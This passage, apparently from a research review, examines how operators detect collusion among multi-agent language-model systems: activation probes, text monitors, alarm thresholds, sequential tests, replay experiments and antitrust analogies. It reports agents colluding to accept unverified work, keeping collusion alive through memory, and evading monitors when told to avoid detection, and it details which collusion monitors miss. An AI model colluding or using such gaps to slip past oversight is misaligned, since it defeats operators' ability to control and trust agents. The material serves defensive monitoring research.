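This reader has an advantage over a real monitor because it is given the target option. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it still caught only 5 percent of attempts, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 10 percent. On code review it caught 36 percent.

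The main reason is that in 57 percent of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public, and the reader caught none of these. A reader of positions that caught every other attempt without a false alarm would still catch only 43 percent of the total. The actual figure is much lower because honest agents also argue for the target, for instance when the chair has mentioned costs.

Most of the silent attempts failed. They make up 19 percent of the successful attempts and, by the same figures, about 84 percent of the failed ones. Missing a failed attempt does less immediate damage, but the same agents may try again.

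Any monitor that sees only public messages faces this limit, however capable it is. In the silent attempts, the messages contain no argument it can use as evidence, so it has to rely on indirect clues such as tone, hedging or unusual word choice.

Mohsin and Rahman overstate their result when they call their reader an upper bound. Their word classifier and their better model judge caught 20 and 25 percent of attempts from the same messages, so both must have used something besides the agents' positions. The reader's 5 percent is a limit only on monitors that track what agents argue for. The test also leaves out timing, since the agents spoke in a fixed order, as well as tool calls and records of who contacted whom. An operator with those records may be able to detect attempts that leave no trace in the debate.

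The result still matters when comparing probes with text monitors. The probe's higher recall in this test mostly reflects its access to a context containing the secret instruction, which the text monitors did not have.

### A probe trained on free choices

The decision probe is the best evidence that activations contain information about the choice itself. It was trained on 674 agents that both agreed in private and voted for the target, and 560 that refused. Its training data did not include the refusal note, but it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93. Removing the instruction and private messages lowered the AUROC to 0.73.

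The detector is much weaker as an alarm. Its recall before the vote was 19 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Expanding its training data with honest episodes that had no collusion instruction raised this to 30 percent, and adding honest free-choice episodes raised it to 45 percent. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, recall was 24 percent. Mohsin and Rahman describe these improved versions as exploratory, so the 45 percent figure may be somewhat too high.

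The probe's worst false alarms came from honest teams, because it responds more to private agreement than to a hidden purpose. More examples of joiners helped little, raising the basic version's recall only from 10 percent with 160 joiners to 14 percent with all 674. Better honest examples helped more, which suggests that anyone building such a probe should first collect records of legitimate private teamwork.

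### A goal trained into the weights

To remove the instruction entirely, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted, leaving the instruction out, and another copy on the replies of honest teammates. On ten new cases, they put one of the copies in the coalition's seats and gave every agent an honest prompt. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders voted for the target 96 percent of the time, and the copy trained on honest teammates never did.

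The hard-negative probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with 0.93. A classifier trained on the public words of the same episodes reached 0.81. The probes still reached 0.99 and 0.89 on only the messages written before any coalition member had argued for the target in public. So the probes can respond to something other than an instruction in the prompt.

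It is less clear what the probes detect. Colluders may write in a particular style, and fine-tuning could have left a trace of that style in the model. The copy trained on honest replies controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for a trace of style. Mohsin and Rahman also cite Boxo and colleagues (2025), whose more general probes performed near chance on a behaviour trained into a model's weights.

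The thresholds from the committee task didn't transfer either. The hard-negative probe flagged every run with the colluding copy, but also 21 percent of runs with the honest copy and 28 percent of runs with the original model. The decision probe gave no false alarms but flagged only 14 percent of the collusive runs.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses the probe's direction when it colludes. Mohsin and Rahman erased the direction while colluders were writing, and the colluders' success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. The direction therefore plays some part in carrying out the scheme, but adding it to refusers was not enough to make them collude.

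### Collusion that nobody ordered

The probe did no better than chance on emergent collusion (AUROC 0.50) when Mohsin and Rahman applied it without retraining to published episodes of the review game. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes used their channel to openly discuss accepting each other's work.

The comparison between the probe and the word classifier was probably uneven, because the probe was trained on a different task and the paper does not say what the word classifier was trained on. Colluding agents also may not agree openly. Rose and colleagues found almost no open agreement in the verdicts and reflections from their own runs of the game. Still, an operator that used only the probe, without word counts, would have missed collusion that was visible in the text.

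### How far to trust the study

Mohsin and Rahman registered several of their tests before running them and published their data and code, which makes their results easier to check than most in this field. But their models have only 14 to 32 billion parameters, and a larger model might represent its decisions more clearly. Both tasks follow the same script, and one author wrote all the instructions. The colluders mostly followed orders, and so did the refusers, except those in the free-choice episodes.

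Some labels are also doubtful. An automatic check found that agents in 24 percent of the refusal episodes seemed to side with the target, mostly in private, and nobody reviewed these cases by hand. If a quarter of the refusers were really colluding, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.88 against them. That effect is too small to explain the NARCBench recipe's AUROC of 0.46. Correcting for this mislabeling would raise the 0.61 measured without the instruction to about 0.64, which doesn't change the conclusion.

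### A checklist for claimed detectors

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a protocol for testing any collusion monitor. The table lists the protocol as questions about a claimed detector, with answers for Rose and colleagues' probes.

| Question | Error that it exposes | Rose and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it score cases before the outcome, including failed attempts? | Reading the result | Partly: the transfer tasks include failed attempts, but the scores use each agent's final response |
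| Do the honest cases include agents that received the instruction and refused? | Detecting that an instruction arrived | No |
| Does it work with the instruction removed from the context? | Detecting the instruction's text | Not tested |
| Does it separate agents that had the same prompt but decided differently? | Detecting the prompt, not the choice | Not tested |
| Does it beat a classifier that uses only message length and position? | Relying on superficial differences | Not reported |
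| How much could a good reader find in the same public messages? | Overrating a lead over text monitors | Partly: a strong judge with suitable examples found every blackjack team |
| Does it work when no prompt mentions collusion? | Detecting only instructed collusion | Tested, with a best AUROC of 0.73 in the review game |
| What is its recall at 1 percent false alarms or fewer, and on how many honest cases? | A good AUROC that hides a poor alarm | 0.38 on the transfer tasks, with 36 honest runs |
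| Does its threshold hold for new wordings and tasks? | A false-alarm rate that rises in use | Not tested |

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committee episodes after the vote, but the paper by Rose and colleagues is inconsistent about the timing. One appendix describes activations averaged over the three rounds of debate, which would exclude the vote, while another says they were measured at the final voting prompt. Anyone relying on the perfect committee results should check the code.

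Rose and colleagues tried to stop their probes from using the instruction by placing it only in the colluders' system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) and giving all four agents an identical prompt for the final vote. But the system prompt is still part of the context when they record the activation, so it can affect the score. Their other check, a probe that failed to separate two halves of the honest agents, doesn't rule this out because neither half had the instruction. They attribute the signal to how each agent understands its role, and an agent could understand its role and still reject it.

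Mohsin and Rahman also reran the NARCBench code on its published activations and reproduced the AUROC of 1.00 on committees. On the transfer tasks, they combined all the runs instead of averaging the results for each task. The best methods then reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and a recall of 17 to 23 percent at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Combining the runs is the more realistic test for an operator that wants one threshold for several kinds of work.

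A detector of secret instructions would therefore also score high on instructed collusion, since the colluders in the transfer tasks and in blackjack had such instructions. Rose and colleagues may already have the data to test this. They discarded four transfer runs on Qwen3-32B because agents ignored the instruction, and GPT-OSS-20B refused or failed to collude in every run of three tasks. If the probes give low scores to these agents that didn't collude, the case that the probes detect collusion becomes much stronger.

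## Setting the alarm and combining weak signals

On simulated committees, Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 24 percent at a 0.1 percent rate. If it performed equally well for an operator running 100,000 groups of agents, 10 of which collude, nearly all of its alarms would be false at either rate.

| False-alarm rate | Colluding groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Reviews per colluding group found |
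| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 223 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3% | 43 |

At two hours per review, one person would need about a year to complete the reviews for the looser threshold and about five weeks for the stricter one. The stricter threshold requires a fifth as much review time per colluding group found, but it finds only about half as many groups.

The 100 false alarms are a rough estimate. Mohsin and Rahman measured the 0.1 percent rate on 3,894 honest episodes, so it is based on only four false alarms. The true number in this example could plausibly be between about 30 and 250.

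### Reviewing in stages

An operator can keep the looser threshold if a slower monitor checks the alarms before people do. Suppose a language-model judge reads the full logs of the 1,004 flagged groups and forwards 80 percent of the colluding ones and 5 percent of the honest ones. Reviewers would then get about 54 cases, three or four of them collusive. They would do about half the work that the stricter threshold requires and find more collusion.

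The operator has to measure that 5 percent on honest groups that the probe has already flagged. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest teams that talked in private, and a judge may well flag the same teams. If the judge flagged 40 percent of the honest groups it received from the probe, reviewers would get about 400 cases.

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in stages. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a model reads each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* adds that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and that none reached the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day over five months, which a small team can read.

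The number of reviewers can also determine the threshold. In public health, a daily search for disease clusters at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. Health officials cannot investigate that many, so *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) suggests a level of 1/365, which gives about one false alarm a year.

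### Multiplying the evidence

A second signal can make an alarm much more convincing. The usual calculation starts with the odds of collusion before any alarm and multiplies them by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears in colluding groups than in honest ones. For the probe at its looser threshold, this ratio is 0.45/0.01 = 45.

In the example, the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000. A flag from the probe raises them to 45 to 10,000, a probability of 0.4 percent. Suppose a text monitor with a recall of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent also flags the group. Its likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become

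(1/10,000) × 45 × 50 = 0.225,

and the probability of collusion is 0.225/1.225, or about 18 percent.

This calculation assumes that when one monitor flags an honest group, the other is no more likely to flag it too. Suppose instead that both monitors react to private teamwork, and that among groups the probe has flagged, the text monitor flags 20 percent of the honest ones and 60 percent of the colluding ones. The second likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.20 = 3 instead of 50.

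| Among 100,000 groups | Honest groups with both flags | Colluding groups with both flags | Probability of collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent monitors | 10 | 2.25 | 18% |
| Monitors with a shared cause | 200 | 2.7 | 1.3% |

An operator can detect this problem without any examples of collusion by running both monitors on 10,000 honest groups and counting how many groups get both flags. About one group would get both if the monitors were independent, compared with about 20 for the monitors with a shared cause.

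The scores of agents in a group can also be correlated because they share a cause, such as a common model. Rose and colleagues assume that individual agents' scores are independent when they derive two of their group scores, but they acknowledge that this will generally not hold. Suppose a monitor averages the scores of four agents, and the scores of honest agents have a correlation of 0.3. A threshold that would give 1 percent false alarms if the scores were independent then gives about 4.6 percent.

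Signals from different records are less likely to share a cause than signals from the same record. A text judge and a word classifier use the same sentences, whereas the access log of a shared store and the quality of the accepted work come from separate systems. Even these two signals can share a cause, because a hard task may produce both more contact and more mistakes.

### Searching for a coalition of unknown size

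A monitor usually also has to work out which agents are in the coalition. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or about 10³⁰ for 100 agents. No computer can score them all, and the highest score among so many groups will be high even if every agent is honest.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they look for disease clusters on a map. Kulldorff's scan statistic (1997) compares the number of cases inside and outside a circle, repeats this for circles of many sizes and positions, and reports the one with the highest likelihood ratio. Searching only circles is fast but can miss a long, thin cluster. Agents have no map, so restricting the search by shape would be hard to justify.

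Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that for many common scores the search needs no such restriction. One of these scores compares a group's total count C with the count B that past data predict:

F = C ln(C/B) + B − C, if C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise.

For agents, C could be the number of suspicious messages. The analyst sorts the agents by the ratio of actual to expected messages, then scores the top agent, the top two, the top three, and so on. One of these groups always has the highest score of any possible group. If the best group included one agent but left out another with a higher ratio, the analyst could drop the first or add the second without lowering the score.

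In this invented example, each row gives the score of the group that contains that agent and all those above it.

| Agent | Suspicious messages | Expected | Ratio | Score of the group so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The highest-scoring group is A and B. Agent C has the largest number of suspicious messages, but it writes so much that most of them are expected. The analyst scored six groups instead of 63.

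The score of 4.1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 62, but the analyst should not multiply the prior odds by 62, because the search picked the best of many groups. To judge the score, the analyst needs to know how high the best score gets when nobody colludes. Abrams and colleagues describe the traditional method, which is to simulate many data sets without collusion and run the whole search on each. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, found that such simulations can lead to many false alarms and recommended comparing with real historical data when there is enough. An operator with thousands of honest runs should therefore compare the score with the best score from each of those runs.

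Mohsin and Rahman applied two such searches to the scores of a probe. One compares the average score inside a group with the average outside it:

S = (average inside − average outside) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)),

where k is the size of the group. This ranks groups in the same way as the formula for unknown coalition sizes that Rose and colleagues derived but did not test. It named the colluders perfectly, but mostly because the probe recognises the secret instruction.

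At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the search caught 76 percent of attempts, while taking the highest score of any agent caught 86 percent. Lone colluders were the hardest to detect. Among coalitions of two to seven members, the search had its lowest recall for those of seven, which left only one honest agent for comparison. Neill reports the same weakness in Kulldorff's statistic, which has little power when an outbreak affects most of the map. An operator can therefore use the highest score to raise the alarm and the search to decide whose transcripts to read.

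Neill's shortcut works for scores that add up a separate amount for each agent. The operator still needs graph methods for evidence about pairs of agents, such as correlated bids or repeated contact.

### Watching a group over time

Many coalitions will give only weak evidence in any one episode, so a monitor should add up evidence as episodes arrive. If it repeats an ordinary test after each episode and raises an alarm at the first positive result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent tests at a 1 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

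*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect on evaluations of language models. A standard test, run at the 5 percent level after every observation, gave false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another. A sequential test gave false alarms on 3 percent and still detected 97 percent of real changes in the first dataset and 83 to 100 percent in the second, depending on the change.

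A sequential test keeps a running total of the evidence, W, which starts at 1. After each episode, the monitor multiplies W by a likelihood ratio. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the ratio for a monitor that either flags an episode or does not. If the monitor flags at most a share p of honest episodes and the operator expects it to flag a share r of collusive ones, the factor is

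- r/p for a flagged episode, and
- (1 − r)/(1 − p) for an unflagged one.

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.30, a flag multiplies W by 6 and an unflagged episode multiplies it by about 0.74. The operator raises the alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever raising an alarm about an honest group. For α = 1 percent, the threshold is 100.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
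| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| W | 0.74 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 14 | 11 | 64 | 47 | 282 |

The alarm goes off in the ninth episode. The threshold works because W does not grow on average for an honest group, since 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1. Even if the monitor stops each honest group when its W reaches 100, the average of W over all honest groups cannot exceed 1, so at most 1 percent of them can ever reach 100. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the operator checks W.

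The base rate still matters. With α = 1 percent, the operator could get up to 1,000 false alarms from 100,000 honest groups, though now over the whole period of monitoring. To expect at most one, it needs a threshold of 100,000. A colluding group whose episodes trigger flags 30 percent of the time takes about 14 episodes to reach the threshold of 100 used for α = 1 percent, and about 36 to reach 100,000. The operator can therefore get a very low false-alarm rate if it can wait and the group keeps colluding.

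The detector also has to recognise the same group across sessions. Ghanem points out that a detector that starts over with each session never accumulates weak evidence across them, and proposes linking sessions through stable agent identifiers.

The choice of r affects what the test can find. If a colluding group triggers flags in only 10 percent of episodes, its W will usually shrink over a long run in this example, even though 10 percent is twice the honest rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* addresses this by averaging W over several values of r, but some collusion will still escape. The paper gives an upper limit on how many extra flags a group can collect without an alarm. This limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so a group could collect roughly twice as many extra flags over four times as many episodes.

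The test requires that, whatever has happened so far, the chance that the monitor flags an honest group's next episode is at most p. Episodes need not be independent. An average false-alarm rate of 5 percent does not guarantee this limit. If one honest team often works in private and the monitor flags 20 percent of its episodes, W will grow and almost certainly reach 100, typically after about 40 episodes. The operator should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of team and check how flags cluster before multiplying them.

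Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no. Rose and colleagues propose converting each result into a p-value, the chance of a score at least that high in an honest episode, and then into a factor for W:

(1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.64, so it takes four results of 0.01 in a row to pass a threshold of 100. The method requires this much evidence because it doesn't rely on knowing how collusive scores behave. Rose and colleagues also suggest clearing a group when W falls below a lower limit, but that step does rely on this knowledge, so it is unsuitable for an operator without good examples of collusion. They did not test this sequential method on agents.

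Other researchers have applied sequential tests to single agents. *E-valuator* (2025) uses them to decide at each step whether an agent is failing at its task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that an operator can replace 1/α with a lower threshold estimated from past runs. This catches more cases, but an unlucky sample of past runs can produce too many false alarms.

### Setting the threshold on honest traffic

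All these calculations need the false-alarm rate, which the operator must measure on its own honest runs. The standard method, split-conformal calibration, makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. The operator scores m honest episodes that it did not use for training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the target false-alarm rate. With 999 honest episodes and α = 1 percent, this is the 990th score.

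The method needs at least 99 honest episodes for a rate of 1 percent and 999 for a rate of 0.1 percent. Even then, the rate holds only on average over possible samples of honest episodes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) mentions older work on how many episodes a stronger guarantee requires. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the target, the operator needs at least 299 honest episodes for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent, and must set the threshold at the highest score among them.

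New episodes also have to resemble the old ones. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which uses a sequential test to monitor a model server, requires the distribution of prompts, the model, the hardware and the serving software to stay the same. The calibration data must also come from a period when the operator knows the system was honest, because the guarantee covers only deviations that begin later.

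Mohsin and Rahman show that a threshold set on one task can produce more false alarms on another. They set a probe's threshold to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate on either committees or code review, then applied it to the other task. The probe still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of at least 0.966, but the false-alarm rate rose to 2.5 percent for one transfer and 4.0 percent for the other. For 100,000 groups, this would mean 2,500 or 4,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

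Honest agents with extra instructions also scored higher when the instructions used wording that was not in the probe's training data. When Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold on a wording they had kept out of training, the false-alarm rate was 1.0 percent against a target of 1 percent and 5.6 percent against a target of 5 percent.

An operator can therefore reset a threshold without any new examples of collusion:

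1. Collect honest episodes of the new task, including permitted private teamwork, with the model, tools and prompts that agents will actually use.
2. Make sure some of the prompts use wordings that the monitor did not see in training.
3. Set the threshold on one part of these episodes and measure the false-alarm rate on the rest.
4. Repeat this after any change to the model, the prompts or the tools.

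A sudden fall in alarms is also a reason to check the threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents about the monitor, recall at the old threshold fell from 87 to 71 percent. It fell to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. False alarms almost disappeared too, because all the scores had shifted down. Resetting the threshold restored much of the recall.

Agents that learn from their work can change even when the operator doesn't update them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on groups of agents for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate. As with AcMAS, updating the baseline automatically could make gradual collusion part of it, so people should check a sample of the new episodes before adding them.

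### Audits that fuse several tests

Some audits combine several tests of agents' visible behaviour into one result. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) applies text-based tests to repeated runs of fixed groups and combines them in a sequential test. Because the groups are fixed, an operator has to know which agents to test together. Ghanem notes that the audit relies on the mutual information between agents' outputs and results, and that its evaluation gave agents no tools and varied the hidden codes only within a fixed family. Good results under those conditions would not show how the audit performs on agents that can pass information through files or tool calls.

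In Ghanem's own design, which is still untested, a classifier learns from labelled episodes how much weight to give each of five signals, and separate honest episodes set the alarm threshold. Because the classifier takes all the signals as input, it can learn that two of them usually appear together and avoid counting the same evidence twice. But it needs examples of collusion, and its weights may not suit a coalition that communicates differently from the ones in those examples.

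An operator without such examples can raise an alarm when any one test does, as long as the tests' false-alarm rates add up to no more than the total it allows. If five tests split a total of 0.1 percent equally, each gets 0.02 percent and needs about 5,000 honest episodes to set its threshold. The operator can also safely average the likelihood ratios and compare the average with 1/α. For the two signals with ratios of 45 and 50, the average is 47.5, while the product is 2,250. Averaging protects against shared causes but gives up nearly all the benefit of a second signal, so the operator has good reason to measure how often the tests flag the same honest groups.

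Combining tests does not help detect collusion that all of them miss, such as the coordination through open, truthful statements that Ghanem warns about. The audit should therefore also include a judge that reads the messages.

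## Confirming a suspicion

An alarm gives an operator a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that agents coordinated. Similarly, when statistical screens flag suspicious prices, competition authorities search offices, question staff and offer leniency to a cartel member that confesses. An operator of AI agents can also copy a run and repeat it with one thing changed.

### What the law requires

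Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but similar prices are not in themselves an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough for a lawsuit to proceed past the complaint. Courts look for "plus factors", such as private contact between competitors or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. A civil claimant then has to show that an agreement was more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

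EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves such a practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. *Eturas* (2016) is closer to the case of AI agents. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. Proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that they knew of it. For AI agents, a log of who read each message would show which agents knew of it.

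The same rules apply to pricing algorithms. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, describe a March 2024 filing in which two US agencies argued that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines likewise hold a firm responsible for an algorithm under its control. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, targeted information sharing between landlords. But in 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken the law merely by licensing the same pricing software as one another.

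Some US states have gone further. Under a California law in force since January 2026, claimants no longer have to allege facts tending to rule out independent action. New York restricted algorithmic rent-setting, but a federal court has blocked part of that law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026). Two pricing agents that keep prices high only by watching each other probably break neither US nor EU cartel law, unless an investigator finds contact between the firms or an exchange of private data.

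### Tests on a copy of the run

An operator can investigate its own agents with four tests. Each can produce evidence of collusion, but each leaves an innocent explanation to check.

| Test | Result that points to collusion | Innocent explanation that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove or reword a message | The receiver no longer takes the harmful action | The message contained facts that the receiver needed for its task |
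| Separate the agents from the start | Isolated copies follow the rules | The agents lost permitted help and had to work differently |
| Replace a partner | The suspect behaves differently with a partner that does not cooperate | The new partner does better work or explains it more clearly |
| Change the incentive | The conduct appears only when the group gains from it | Each agent responds to the reward on its own |

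To test a message, the operator restores the run to the moment before the receiver read it, removes the message and lets the agents continue. A single replay is not enough. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) saved social-deduction games at the start of each day and replayed them with one player's messages reworded. It also ran two replays without rewording for each player on each day, because its model could give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares distributions of outcomes instead of single runs.

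Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged replay a placebo. They study whether replacing one action can rescue a failed task, and measure the effect as

success rate with the change − success rate with the placebo.

The same calculation works for collusion. Suppose a reviewer approves defective work in 18 of 20 placebo replays and in 6 of 20 replays without its partner's message. The effect is 60 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 tests. With five replays of each kind, 5 approvals against 2 is also a 60-point effect, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

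The operator can then test edited versions of the message on the reviewer to find out which part mattered. One version keeps the facts about the work but drops a proposal such as "I'll accept yours if you accept mine". If the reviewer still approves, the facts were probably enough. Another version keeps the meaning but changes the wording and layout. If the reviewer stops approving, the agents may be using a code, although some models are sensitive to wording anyway.

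A restored run may also differ from the original without the operator noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment in 24 states and restored each one. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number stream, and adding it removed every difference. An operator should therefore compare unchanged replays with the original run as well as with each other. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model. With a hosted model, exact replay may be impossible, so the operator has to compare how often outcomes occur over many replays.

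Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that editing the history does not undo what has already happened. If a message led an agent to change a file, deleting the message does not change the file back. To measure the message's full effect, the operator has to restart from a point before the message arrived.

### When agents keep colluding without a partner or reward

The review game shows how much the starting point matters. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran it on ten models, with tasks that involved analysing code, extracting records or searching data. Both agents accepted work without the required log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the published runs for each model. In the last column, a pair counts as "settled" if it had a mutual acceptance with at least four episodes left and then went without one in at most one later episode.

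| Model | Episodes with mutual acceptance | Runs with any | Runs that settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 60% |
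| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 10% |

These rates measure how often pairs broke the rule together, whether or not they had agreed to. Luo and colleagues also ran what amounts to a partner test from the first episode, pairing an ordinary Qwen3.6 agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts. The ordinary agent did so in 69 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when its partner was also ordinary. The main cause of this model's rule-breaking is therefore probably the feedback, which marks each agent's rejections as wrong.

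In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono waited until a pair's second mutual acceptance to make each change. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| A notice that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| A 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
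| The same penalty and an audit message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| No reward, and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, no pair colluded without a reward to start it, but once collusion had formed, the agents' memory kept it going. An operator that only stopped the reward might therefore wrongly conclude that it had little to do with how the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs behaved.

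Replacing an agent's partner can mislead in the same way. With the reward off, DeepSeek agents almost always kept accepting unverified work beside a newcomer that never accepted any. They may have formed this habit with their old partners, even though it looks like a personal one. The other two models responded more to the change. GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate was 73 percent with the newcomer and 88 percent with the old partner, and Gemini's was 56 percent with the newcomer and 100 percent with the old partner.

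Deleting past messages can lead an investigator to clear the wrong pairs. Without their past chat, the five Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still accepted each other's work in 96 percent of episodes, while the ten that had never agreed did so in 22 percent. An investigator who expected collusion to stop once the messages were deleted would have cleared the five pairs that had agreed and suspected the other ten. Cahyono suggests that the agreeing pairs had restated their agreement elsewhere in memory, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

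The remedy is to start the test before the suspicious conduct begins. The operator restores the agents to their state before the first relevant message, or uses fresh agents, and runs the whole period with and without the suspected cause. Keppo and colleagues changed the incentive from the start in their pricing experiment. Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price, well below what two patient sellers charged.

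This works only if fresh agents behave properly by default. Cahyono also tried replacing one of two colluding sellers in three simulated markets. Both prices then stayed in the collusive range for only 9 of 30 periods, compared with all 30 when neither seller was replaced. But the fresh sellers started with prices above the monopoly price, so the change was not a return to competition.

### Agents that report other agents

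Leniency programmes work because each cartel member fears that another will confess first, and because confessions come with documents the authority can check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI agents. Some agents would earn a bounty for reporting others they work or compete with, while others would only watch messages, prices or shared memory. It argues that even imperfect reports can deter collusion by raising the perceived risk of detection. That requires agents to know about the risk and care about the penalty, and Cahyono's results with a 10-point penalty give some reason to doubt that they will.

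A bounty also creates a reason to make false reports. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes an anonymous scheme in which a whistleblower must submit encrypted evidence and a deposit, and receives a reward once the system's manager confirms the collusion. Suppose the reward is 10 points, and an agent loses a deposit of 5 if the manager rejects its report. If the manager wrongly confirms a false report with probability q, a false report gains points on average when 10q > 5(1 − q), or when q is above one third. Such a scheme therefore depends on the manager's ability to check reports against independent records.

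There is little evidence that agents report each other without a reward. In the work channel that Kaushik and colleagues studied, no ordinary agent accused a schemer. Agents may be more forthcoming when someone asks. In another of Cahyono's experiments, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". Colluding agents answered truthfully all 60 times, even though they had accepted the partner's work in 50 of those cases.

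An operator can therefore get useful answers without a leniency programme, at least from this model. Unlike a cartel authority, the operator can also question a copy of each agent separately, so that the original never learns of the investigation. But the auditor in this experiment had to know what to ask, whereas a firm that confesses can describe meetings the authority never knew about.

### Written reasoning as testimony

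An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence because it often predicts what the agent does next. In the published review-game runs, when Qwen3.6 agents that had been rejecting work wrote a note that loosened the rule, they accepted work in the next episode 64 percent of the time. After other notes, they did so 11 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97 and 0 percent.

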